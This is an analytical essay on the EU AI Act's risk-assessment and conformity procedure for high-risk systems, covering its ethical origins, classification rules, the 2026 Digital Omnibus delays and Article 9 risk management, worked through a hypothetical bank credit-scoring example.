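# Risk assessment and auditing under the EU AI Act, and the objection that high-risk use continues once the assessment is filed

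## Where the Act's idea of trustworthy AI comes from and how its procedure works

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI, sets conditions for "high-risk" uses that can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and leaves most other uses alone. An amending regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed parts of the Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Under the Act's central procedure, a company must assess a high-risk system, test it and declare that it meets the legal requirements before selling it.

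A hypothetical bank receives 50,000 loan applications a year and scores every applicant with an AI system bought from a software company. Out of every 10,000 applicants, the system wrongly refuses 940 who would have repaid. That is 4,700 people a year without a loan they should have had. Few of them will ever learn that the score was wrong, and they can hardly check the system themselves. Who must check it before the bank uses it, and who can stop the bank if the check was poor or the errors turn out worse than expected?

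The Act's answer combines a list of ethical requirements from 2019 with a much older way of regulating toys, lifts and other products.

### The expert group's guidelines

In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, wanted European companies to catch up with American and Chinese ones, and it faced growing public unease about AI. It did not yet want a new law. According to Smuha and Yeung in *The European Union's AI Act*, this was because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, had only just taken effect, and industry was warning that more regulation would stifle innovation. The Commission instead convened a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members, to write voluntary guidelines. Yeung was a member of the group, and Smuha coordinated it until July 2019.

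The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented its final text on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, where "robust" means working reliably both technically and in its social setting. The group offered guidance only on the ethical and robust parts and, as Smuha and Yeung point out, left it to the EU to make sure that AI systems were also lawful.

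Four principles underlie the guidelines: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Seven more practical requirements follow.

- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed decisions, and someone can supervise the system and step in.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is accurate, reliable and resistant to attack, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
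- **Privacy and data governance:** developers protect personal data and control the quality of the data they use.
- **Transparency:** people can trace and understand decisions, and know that they are dealing with an AI system.
- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** developers avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible to people with disabilities, and involve those it affects.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** developers consider the effects on society, democracy and the environment, including future generations.
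- **Accountability:** someone answers for the results, auditors can examine the data and design, and people can obtain redress.

To help organisations apply these requirements, the group attached a list of questions to its guidelines. Organisations tested the list between June and December 2019, and in July 2020 the group released a revised version, a self-assessment checklist called the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. The guidelines had no legal force, so they would not have legally prevented the software company behind the bank's system from filling in the checklist, finding the 940 wrong refusals, and selling the system anyway.

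### The dispute over red lines

Some members of the group had wanted more than a checklist. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the task of defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, they had a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then pressed the group to drop the term. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text, which treats several of the same uses as "concerns".

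According to Klöver and Fanta, 26 of the 52 members came from companies or their lobby associations and four were ethics experts. Their account of who wanted what relies largely on critics of the outcome, particularly Metzinger and Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC. The head of Digitaleurope, the industry association that Pachl held chiefly responsible, declined to comment. Pressure also came from two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi. After they threatened to withdraw, a section on long-term risks, such as highly intelligent systems becoming independent, was reduced to a footnote.

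Metzinger accused companies of "ethics washing", or taking part in ethical debates to postpone or prevent binding law. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy, and an unethical company with robust AI will behave unethically more effectively. Yet he also thought the guidelines were the best text in the world on the subject. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) shared his disappointment, though he had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not adopt. The digital rights organisation Access Now took a more favourable view in *Algorithmic accountability*. It saw real value in the fact that the principles, although voluntary, rested on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights,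 which is binding.

The guidelines did not prevent a law. In June 2019 the same expert group recommended new legal safeguards, including a precautionary approach to "unacceptable" risks. The Commission set out a plan for legislation in a White Paper in February 2020 and proposed the Act in April 2021. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introductory note to the Act, attributes the change of course to the legal gaps the group had identified, demands from civil society, and some companies' wish for legal certainty. The charge that the guidelines delayed a law has more support. Klöver and Fanta report that the group broke off its discussion of laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines on time. On that evidence the delay was months rather than years, though nobody can say how soon the Commission would have acted without a voluntary text to point to.

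As for the red lines, some of them came back. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine practices that the law now prohibits. Measured against Metzinger's list, the result is mixed:

- **Scoring of citizens:** Article 5 bans it where the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context.
- **Facial recognition:** the same article bans live identification by police in public places, but with exceptions for finding victims and missing persons, preventing serious threats, and locating suspects of serious crimes.
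- **AI in disguise:** the Act imposes a duty of disclosure for certain systems, not a ban.
- **Autonomous weapons:** these fall outside the Act, which does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

The reply to Metzinger is partly fair. Binding prohibitions now exist, but they are narrower than the ones he wanted.

### What became binding

Recital 27 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) restates the seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles". A recital is an explanatory paragraph before the articles of an EU law, and it creates no duties. The duties are in the articles, and most of those below apply only to high-risk systems. The table follows the current wording in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

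| Requirement of 2019 | Binding articles | Recital text or voluntary codes only |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 (people can oversee, override and stop the system); Article 27 (rights assessment by certain deployers) | The general aim that AI should serve people and respect their dignity |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 9 (risk management); Article 15 (accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity) | Little |
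| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 (quality of data); the GDPR continues to govern privacy | Little |
| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13 (documentation, logs, instructions); Article 50 (disclosure); Article 86 (explanation of decisions) | Explainability as a general goal |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10 (examining data for bias and correcting it); Article 16 (accessibility) | Including diverse actors; promoting gender equality and cultural diversity |
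| Societal and environmental well-being | No requirement of its own | Nearly all of it |
| Accountability | Article 17 (quality management and assigned responsibilities); Article 85 (complaints to an authority) | Little |

The largest loss is societal and environmental well-being. No provider has to show that a high-risk system is sustainable or good for society. For example, nobody assessing the bank's system has to ask whether a town is better off when one piece of software decides most of its loans. Article 1 does name environmental protection among the Act's purposes, and serious harm to the environment counts as a "serious incident".

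Some of the requirements that became binding also changed focus. In the guidelines, transparency is largely about the people a system affects. Article 13 instead covers what the deployer is told, so the software company must give the bank clear instructions, including the system's accuracy and known limitations. A refused applicant has to rely on other provisions, which require the bank to inform people about the system's use and explain certain decisions on request.

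### The model of product safety

The expert group supplied much of the content of the high-risk rules, but the rules take their form from the New Legislative Framework, a set of EU acts on the marketing of products. Under this framework, EU law sets essential requirements for a type of product, such as toys or lifts. The manufacturer checks its product against them, with the help of an outside assessor for some products, then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the letters CE. The product can then be sold throughout the EU. National authorities carry out most of their checks on products already on the market, and order dangerous ones off it.

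The AI Act copies this arrangement. Article 3 defines the CE marking as how a provider "indicates" that its system conforms to the law. The mark is therefore the provider's own statement, not a regulator's approval.

In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the expert group, complained in 2020 that the group's few ethicists had served as a "fig leaf". But they called prior conformity assessment, which checks a system before it is sold, the strongest proposal in the Commission's White Paper, because it encourages developers to deal with ethical problems while they are still building the system. They worried that it would cover only high-risk sectors and that harmful systems in other sectors could go unchecked.

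Smuha and Yeung object that the Act's regulatory model treats an AI system as a self-contained product, when such systems usually work inside larger social arrangements, and that it puts the single market ahead of rights. The wording of Article 1 gives them some support, since it defines the Act's purpose as improving the internal market and promoting the uptake of AI "while ensuring" a high level of protection.

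A toaster that overheats will do so in any kitchen, so an engineer can measure its temperature in a laboratory, compare it with a limit, and apply the result to every toaster of that model. The danger of a credit score depends much more on where and how it is used. Those 940 wrong refusals might be spread evenly across all applicants or fall mostly on one ethnic group, depending partly on who applies to this particular bank. The danger also depends on what the bank does with the score and whether a refused applicant can borrow elsewhere. The software company knows little of this when it signs its declaration. The European Commission acknowledges in its published answers on the Act that some risks to fundamental rights "can only be fully identified knowing the context of use".

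Harms to rights are also hard to measure. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which suits burns and electric shocks fairly well, but there is no agreed scale for comparing a discriminatory refusal with an unexplained one. Whether an interference with a right is lawful often depends on whether someone had a good enough reason for it, and testing cannot determine that.

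The person who buys a toaster is usually the person it might burn, and can complain or choose another brand. The software company's customer is the bank, not the loan applicant whom an error might harm. The bank loses some interest on every good borrower it turns away, so it has a reason to care about errors, but its loss may be small compared with the applicant's.

The legislators responded to part of this. In 2023 the European Parliament pushed for a mandatory assessment of effects on fundamental rights, and Article 27 now requires one from certain deployers, including banks that use AI to assess individuals' creditworthiness. This moves part of the inquiry to an organisation that knows the context, but the rest of the procedure still follows the model of product safety law.

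### Tiers, roles and steps

The Commission describes four levels of risk. Prohibited practices are at the top, followed by high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk through a regulated product covered by the laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, or through a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including education, employment, policing and access to essential services. Some other systems, such as chatbots and deepfake generators, are subject to transparency duties. Most AI falls into the lowest level and faces no new obligations. General-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and serve as a base for other systems, have their own rules, so Smuha and Yeung count five tiers.

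The bank's system is high-risk because Annex III lists the evaluation of people's creditworthiness. A much more accurate system with the same purpose would also be high-risk.

A company's duties then depend on its role. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional setting. Here the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank had built the system for its own use, it would be both.

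For a high-risk system such as this one, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The provider decides whether the intended use is prohibited, high-risk or neither.
2. It identifies the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and judges whether the residual risk, the part that remains, is acceptable.
3. It tests the system against measures and thresholds that it has set in advance.
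4. It draws up technical documentation and completes a conformity assessment, either by itself (internal control) or through an outside assessor (a notified body).
5. It signs the EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database.
6. Before first use, certain deployers assess the effects on fundamental rights and notify the national authority of the results.
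7. The deployer uses the system according to the instructions, assigns people to oversee it, and watches for problems.
8. The provider collects information about the system in use, reports serious incidents, and corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls a system that does not conform.
9. The market surveillance authority, the national regulator, can investigate the system and restrict it or take it off the market.

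The software company thus does most of the checking before use, and the bank separately assesses the effects on rights. Either company can choose to stop the system, and the authority can force them to.

The central objection to this procedure is that it lets a high-risk system stay in use once the required assessment exists, even if serious risks remain. The wrongful refusals would continue even though the bank and its supplier held a complete file.

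## Deciding whether a system is high-risk and when the duties begin

The provider first decides alone whether the system is high-risk, and the rest of the procedure depends on that decision. If the software company concludes that its credit-scoring system is not high-risk, it does not have to complete a conformity assessment, and the bank does not have to carry out an assessment of rights. No regulator has to approve that conclusion before the bank starts scoring applicants.

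Article 6 of the Act sets the rules for deciding whether a system is high-risk. The Commission's guidelines on how to apply it were due by 2 February 2026, as Bollard, King and colleagues note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026). The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, more than three months late. A public consultation on the draft ran until 23 July. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission promised to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They will still matter, because Article 80 tells national authorities to use them when they check a provider's classification.

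### The questions a provider has to answer

Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk and one exception. Because Article 5 also bans some systems, a provider has four questions to answer.

1. Does the Act ban the practice? If it does, nobody may sell or use the system for it, and the other questions fall away.
2. Is the system a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or such a product itself, and does the product need a conformity assessment by a third party? If so, it is high-risk under Article 6(1).
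3. Does the provider intend the system for one of the uses in Annex III? If so, it is high-risk under Article 6(2), unless the answer to the last question is yes.
4. Does the system meet one of the four conditions for exemption in Article 6(3), without profiling anyone? This way out is open only to systems that come in through Annex III.

These rules apply only to AI systems, which the Act defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A fixed formula that loan officers wrote by hand might not qualify, even if a bank uses it to refuse many applicants.

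Article 5 does not ban the bank's system. It bans some forms of social scoring, but a score that draws on income and payment history and serves only to decide on loans does not penalise people for conduct in an unrelated part of their lives. That could change if the software company added data on, say, applicants' friendships. In other areas, a small difference can separate a banned use from a high-risk one. For example, an employer may not use AI to read its workers' emotions unless it does so for medical or safety reasons, in which case Article 5 allows the use but the system is high-risk.

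The second question is also easy for the bank, since no product safety law covers loan decisions. It is the difficult one for makers of physical products, and the Digital Omnibus changed the answer for many of them.

### Products and their safety components

The European Commission gives AI used in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a system on the product route. It is less obvious whether software that merely helps a product run well is a "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, narrowed the term because the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

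A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes systems that only assist users, make a product or service run better, automate tasks, add convenience or check quality, as long as safety is not involved. The next paragraph brings a system back in if its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that sends lift cars to the busiest floors would normally fall outside the definition, but software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would not. Under a further paragraph, products that need third-party assessment only because of something like radio interference no longer meet the third-party condition.

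In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations object that companies could present systems that seriously affect workers or users as mere optimisation tools. The wording offers some protection, because the consequences of a system's failure do not depend on how its maker labels it. But the provider is the first to apply that test, and some harms do not look like failures. For example, software that sets the pace of an assembly line may wear people out even when it works as designed.

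In its *Artificial intelligence* pages, Osborne Clarke warns that the Commission's draft guidelines interpret the condition about third-party assessment broadly, so substantially more products may be high-risk than the Act's wording suggests. A manufacturer therefore faces a narrower definition of one condition, but also a broader interpretation of the other if the final guidelines keep this reading.

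The Omnibus largely removed machinery from the regime by moving the EU's Machinery Regulation from section A of Annex I to section B. The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products in section B. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. EDRi calls this a dangerous carve-out and attributes it to pressure from industry and the German government. It argues that machinery law was never meant to deal with bias, opacity or the monitoring of workers.

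That objection is only partly right about monitoring workers. The amended Article 2 limits the Act only for systems that are high-risk through the product route, so software on a factory machine that also rates the workers' performance should still be high-risk under Annex III. However, the European Union's list of provisions that the Commission must carry over into machinery law leaves out Article 26, on the duties of deployers. How well the new rules protect people who work beside these machines will depend mostly on what the Commission writes.

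The Commission can also exempt products that remain in section A, such as toys and medical devices, from individual requirements where the law covering the product already gives equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements.

### The uses in Annex III

Within each of Annex III's eight areas, only particular uses are high-risk. The table condenses the list from the European Commission's draft.

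| Area | Uses that are high-risk |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely; sorting them by sensitive characteristics; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| Education | Deciding on admission; evaluating learning; assessing a person's appropriate level; detecting forbidden behaviour by students |
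| Employment | Recruiting and selecting people; managing working relationships |
| Essential services | Deciding on public benefits; evaluating creditworthiness; assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance; handling emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Assessing the risk of becoming a victim, or of offending; polygraphs; judging evidence; profiling during investigations |
| Migration and borders | Polygraphs; assessing the risk posed by travellers; helping to examine applications; identifying people |
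| Justice and democracy | Assisting courts; influencing elections or referendums |

The list is exhaustive, so a system can do real damage in one of these areas and still fall outside the high-risk duties because its particular use is not listed. The Commission must review the list every year and can add to it. Other laws may still forbid a listed use.

Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, as it appears in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The bank could not change the classification by having a loan officer look at every score, because the list of high-risk uses applies regardless of human involvement. A disclaimer also has little effect if the provider's marketing promotes the use it rules out. The European Commission also treats high-risk uses as intended when a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything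 and does not consistently exclude those uses.

Suppose instead that the bank buys an office assistant whose provider has clearly excluded such uses, and then uses it to rate loan applicants. Under Article 25, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to complete the conformity assessment, and under the amended article the original provider would not have to help or hand over its documentation.

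The actual scoring system falls squarely within point 5(b) of Annex III, the entry on creditworthiness. It would not take much to move it outside, as several examples in the European Commission's draft show:

- A system that scores only companies is not high-risk, even when it also assesses an owner who is backing the company's loan.
- Consumer credit and mortgages count as essential services, but special loans for leisure or travel do not. A system meant for both kinds is high-risk.
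- A system that only sets the price of credit is outside point 5(b), even if it relies on data from a credit score. If one system does both jobs, it is high-risk.
- A system whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud is outside, even if the bank then uses its output to judge creditworthiness.

The last two are hard to justify by the harm involved. An applicant whom the software wrongly flags as a fraudster may lose the loan, as may one with a low score, and an unaffordable interest rate can amount to a refusal. The Commission treats a tool that flags possible fraud in public benefits as high-risk because the flag can lead to benefits being delayed, suspended or refused. The difference arises because Annex III makes an exception for fraud detection in credit but not in benefits.

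### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that would otherwise be high-risk under Annex III. The idea is that some software used in a sensitive area does not materially influence anyone's decision. One of four conditions is enough:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data, sorting documents into fixed categories or spotting duplicates.
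- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by polishing the wording of a letter. It may not change the outcome.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher who suddenly grades more harshly. It may not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing, searching or translating files. A recommendation on the individual case goes beyond preparation.

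The European Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly, but it also states that nobody separately assesses whether the system poses a significant risk. A provider may treat a system as exempt once it fits a condition, read in light of the general rule about influence on decisions, even though some risks remain.

A system that profiles people can never use this exemption. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. Predicting from someone's income and payment record whether they will repay a loan is clearly profiling, though merely grouping people by age or height is not necessarily. The bank's system is therefore always high-risk, even if the software company says the score plays only a small part in the final decision. The rule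 protects employees as well as applicants. In one of the draft's examples, a company uses software to check past hiring decisions for inconsistencies, which might meet the third condition, but the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it does not qualify for the exemption.

A second tool at the same bank reads scanned application forms, copies the name, address and income into the right fields, and returns incomplete forms to the applicant. It does not evaluate anyone. This looks like a clear case of a narrow procedural task, and in its draft the Commission accepts very similar tools for visa files, provided they do not rank documents, hide them or label them as more or less useful.

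The European Commission assesses connected systems as a whole, so that providers cannot avoid the rules by splitting one high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. A procedural tool linked to a high-risk system keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed in outputs that materially influence an individual case. If a bank's form reader records a monthly income of €3,200 as €320 and passes the figure straight to the scoring system, the applicant will probably be refused because of the error. The case for exemption is much better if a loan officer first checks the figures against the original form. The same software could therefore be exempt at one bank while its exemption is doubtful at another, depending on how each bank connects it.

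It is also unclear whether the form reader needs an exemption at all. The draft places tools that help people fill in credit applications outside point 5(b), but it treats tools that translate applications for public benefits as within Annex III and then exempts them. The difference matters because a provider has to register its system if it uses the exemption, but not if it considers the system outside Annex III.

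Some of the Commission's other examples seem generous for an exemption that it says should be narrow. It would exempt software that summarises medical reports for officials who decide on healthcare benefits, reasoning that the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. That is reasonable if officials do read the reports. But offices buy such a tool to spend less time reading, and a summary that leaves out one diagnosis could change the outcome. The provider cannot make sure that busy officials keep checking the reports.

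### Self-exemption and the public register

A provider that relies on the exemption in Article 6(3) has to document its reasoning before it sells the system. The document states the system's purpose and explains why that purpose falls within Annex III, why a particular condition for exemption applies, and why the system does not profile anyone. The provider then registers the system in a public EU database and shows the document to the market surveillance authority on request. Neither the provider nor the deployer then has to meet the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act.

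The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus would have abolished this registration. According to EDRi, that would have left only internal documents, held by companies that the authorities might not even have known about. Parliament and the member states' governments kept the registration but cut two entries from it. The European Commission's *Annex VIII*, a consolidated text dated 27 July 2026, marks points 7 and 9 of section B as deleted. The original wording, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, shows what they were:

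- Point 7 was a short summary of the grounds on which the provider considered its system not to be high-risk.
- Point 9 listed the Member States in which the system was available.

The provider still has to enter its name and contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the condition it relies on. EDRi's complaint that the reasons for self-exemption have gone is therefore slightly too strong, since the public can still see which condition the provider chose, though not why the provider thinks it fits. The entry for the form reader might describe a tool that converts loan applications into structured data and cite the condition on narrow procedural tasks. The provider need not mention whether the data go straight into a credit score, although the exemption may depend on that. A consumer group in Portugal could not tell from the entry whether any Portuguese bank can buy the tool.

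The European Union says that cutting the summary of grounds from the public register reduces costs for systems that pose no significant risk, and that national authorities can still ask for the full assessment. That is a fair answer for an authority that already suspects a problem. But a public register also lets outsiders notice something odd and alert the authority, and the summary was probably the most useful entry for that purpose. The saving also looks small, because the summary was short and the provider has to write down its reasons anyway.

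*Article 80*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires an authority to evaluate a self-exempted system if it has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk. If the system is high-risk, the authority must require the provider to bring it into compliance and may set a deadline. Providers face fines if they miss the deadline or if they misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. The authority can also go on to restrict the system or take it off the market.

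A provider's classification is never final, because the authority can overrule it under Article 80. But the authority acts only after the provider has classified the system, possibly years after, and nothing in Article 80 automatically suspends the system in the meantime. The article also deals specifically with systems exempted under Article 6(3). A provider that wrongly decides its system was never within Annex III has not registered anything, so the authority would have to find out about the system some other way.

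### How often the answer is unclear

In 2023 the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies, working from drafts of the Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be. It could not classify the remaining 40%, so the share of high-risk systems in the sample could have been between 18% and 58%. Most of the unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

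We cannot infer from these figures what share of systems is high-risk today, because the sample was small and Article 6(3) did not yet have its present form. The more lasting finding is that people who worked on the question full time could not classify two in five systems. The Commission's many worked examples should reduce that share, particularly in employment and law enforcement. In product safety, the Omnibus has replaced the definition that companies were trying to interpret, so some of the uncertainty there is new.

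### The dates and the reasons for the delay

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for products. The Omnibus postponed the first date by 16 months (EDRi mistakenly says 15) and the second by 12. The table also covers systems already on the market when the duties begin.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
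| New systems on the product route, Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Existing components of the EU's large IT systems in Annex X, such as its border databases | By 31 December 2030 |
| All other existing systems | Only after a significant change in design |

Press accounts sometimes confuse the two dates in 2030. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) gives 31 December for systems used by public authorities, but in the official text that date applies only to Annex X systems.

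The European Union explains the delay in the recitals. The technical standards that providers need to show compliance were late, and so was the alternative guidance. Many national authorities and the arrangements for outside assessment were also not in place. Under the old timetable, providers would have had to meet broad legal requirements without an agreed way to show that they had, and in some countries without a regulator to consult.

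EDRi accepts that these problems existed but thinks the EU should have solved them with timely guidance and properly funded authorities, without changing the law. EDRi is right that the institutions partly caused the problem, because the Commission missed its deadline for the classification guidelines. By the summer of 2026, however, it was too late to prepare better, and the EU could only postpone the duties or apply them without standards. A short delay therefore seems defensible. The treatment of systems that companies sell before the new dates is much harder to defend.

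### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before a cut-off date only if its design changes significantly after that date. The bans in Article 5 apply regardless. The 2024 Act already contained this exemption, with a cut-off of 2 August 2026. The Omnibus tied the cut-off to the new dates, which moved it to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and, on the natural reading, to August 2028 for products.

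According to recital 39 of the Omnibus, a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the cut-off may keep selling the same type and model without additional requirements or certification, as long as the design stays the same.

In the lending example, the software company could therefore license its scoring system to one small bank in November 2027, then sell the same system to the larger bank in 2029 and to fifty more after that, without ever completing a conformity assessment. Article 111 refers to "operators", a term that includes deployers, so the banks would not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights either. Data protection and anti-discrimination law would still apply to them.

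Several critics expect companies to take advantage of this. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the timetable gives companies an incentive to launch systems early, especially the riskier ones, because they carry the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gave the example of a hiring system that goes on sale before December 2027 and stays outside the law indefinitely. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, predicted that a large share of the high-risk systems launched before then would never have to comply.

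The official text supports their reading of the law. How many companies will hurry is unclear, and none of the three gives figures. A company that rushes saves the cost of compliance but commits to a design it cannot change much. That is a poor choice for software that needs constant redevelopment, but it could be attractive for a credit model that sells well for years with small adjustments.

This criticism applies even if standards and assessors were not ready. That would justify not requiring compliance in 2026, but by 2035, when the standards will presumably have existed for years, it would no longer justify exempting a system sold in 2027. The legislators could have given all existing systems a later deadline, as they did for those intended for public authorities. There is an ordinary argument for sparing companies that invested under the old rules, but it is weaker for a company that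 launches a product in late 2027, more than three years after the Act entered into force.

Whether an existing system stays exempt now depends largely on what counts as a significant change in design. Recital 177 of the Act equates this with a "substantial modification", defined as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An existing system never had such an assessment, so there is no baseline for judging later changes. It is unclear, for instance, whether the software company could retrain its model on newer loan data without losing the exemption.

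This uncertainty gives the company a bad reason not to improve the system. Suppose that in 2029 it could halve the 940 wrong refusals per 10,000 applicants, but only by redesigning the model. The redesign would probably bring the system under the Act, with the costs of assessment and certification. If the company does nothing, the old version remains exempt and the bank can keep using it.

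## Assessing the risks and judging what remains acceptable

Suppose the software company first sells its scoring system in 2028, too late for the exemption for existing systems. Article 9 of the Act then requires the company, as the provider of a high-risk system, to run a "risk management system". This is a documented procedure that starts before the sale and continues throughout the scoring system's life.

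In the lending example, the company completes the whole procedure and still expects to wrongly refuse loans to 2,820 people a year. Article 9 sets no numerical limit for deciding whether that is too many.

### The steps of Article 9

Article 9, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, sets out these steps:

1. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. For the scoring system, the obvious ones are wrongful refusals, discrimination, and loans to people who cannot afford them.
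2. It estimates and evaluates the risks under intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". For example, a loan officer in a hurry might treat the score as the final decision, although the instructions call for a review.
3. It adds any risks that emerge from data on the system in use. If a large local employer closes, the system may start to misjudge people who have just changed jobs.
4. It adopts measures against the risks.
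5. It judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

The measures have an order of preference. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. It must then add controls, where appropriate, for the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also inform the deployer and, if necessary, offer training. The software company might redesign the way its model reads the irregular income of self-employed people, send borderline scores to a loan officer, and tell the bank that the system is less reliable for applicants with short credit histories. If the company can fix an error in the model, it must do so rather than only mention the error in the manual.

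The provider also has to consider what knowledge and training it can expect the deployer to have, and whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

The article is unclear about whether providers must act on the risks of misuse. Paragraph 2 requires measures against the risks from the first step, which covers only intended use, so a provider might conclude that it must estimate the risks of misuse but need not do anything about them. But paragraph 5 requires the provider to reduce all the risks it has identified and evaluated under paragraph 2. This broader reading makes more sense, since there is little point in estimating a risk that the provider may then ignore.

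### Risks that the provider cannot reduce

Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or through technical information. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces this limit to the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate.

Article 9(3) has a sensible purpose. Some people the bank turns down will borrow from a loan shark instead, and a software company can do very little about illegal lending. But a risk that nobody can reduce may also be the best reason not to sell a system. Read literally, Article 9(3) removes that risk from the assessment, and the provider can then find the remaining risks acceptable.

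How much this matters depends on how easily a risk counts as reducible. A clear warning to the deployer will reduce most risks a little, so on a generous reading few would be excluded. Wrongful refusals are included on any reading, because better data or a different model could prevent some of them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the Act's requirements into questions for providers, asks them whether there are foreseeable risks that they cannot reasonably reduce. Providers who answered honestly would at least put those risks on file, though Article 9 does not specify what should happen next.

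### Combining probability and severity

The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm but does not explain how to combine them. A common way is to use a matrix like the following illustration, which does not come from the Act.

| | Minor harm | Serious harm | Very severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |
| **Occasional** | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
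| **Rare** | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |

Suppose the software company classes a wrongful refusal as a serious harm. It still has to choose a row, which depends on whether it measures probability per application or per year. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that a harm can look improbable in any single interaction and very probable over a year. The chance that a given application ends in a wrongful refusal is 9.4%, which the company might call occasional. The chance that the bank wrongly refuses at least one person during the year is practically 100%. Measuring per year therefore moves the same system from medium to high risk.

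The choice of formula matters too. The simplest is expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is a harmful event, P(E) its probability and s(E) its severity. Suppose the company rates the severity of a wrongful refusal at 3 and that of a mix-up of two people's records that ruins someone's credit for years at 100. If one application in 10,000 leads to a mix-up, the refusals contribute 0.094 × 3 = 0.282 to the total and the mix-ups only 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01. A company that looked only at the total could ignore the mix-ups, although they would ruin the credit of about five people a year.

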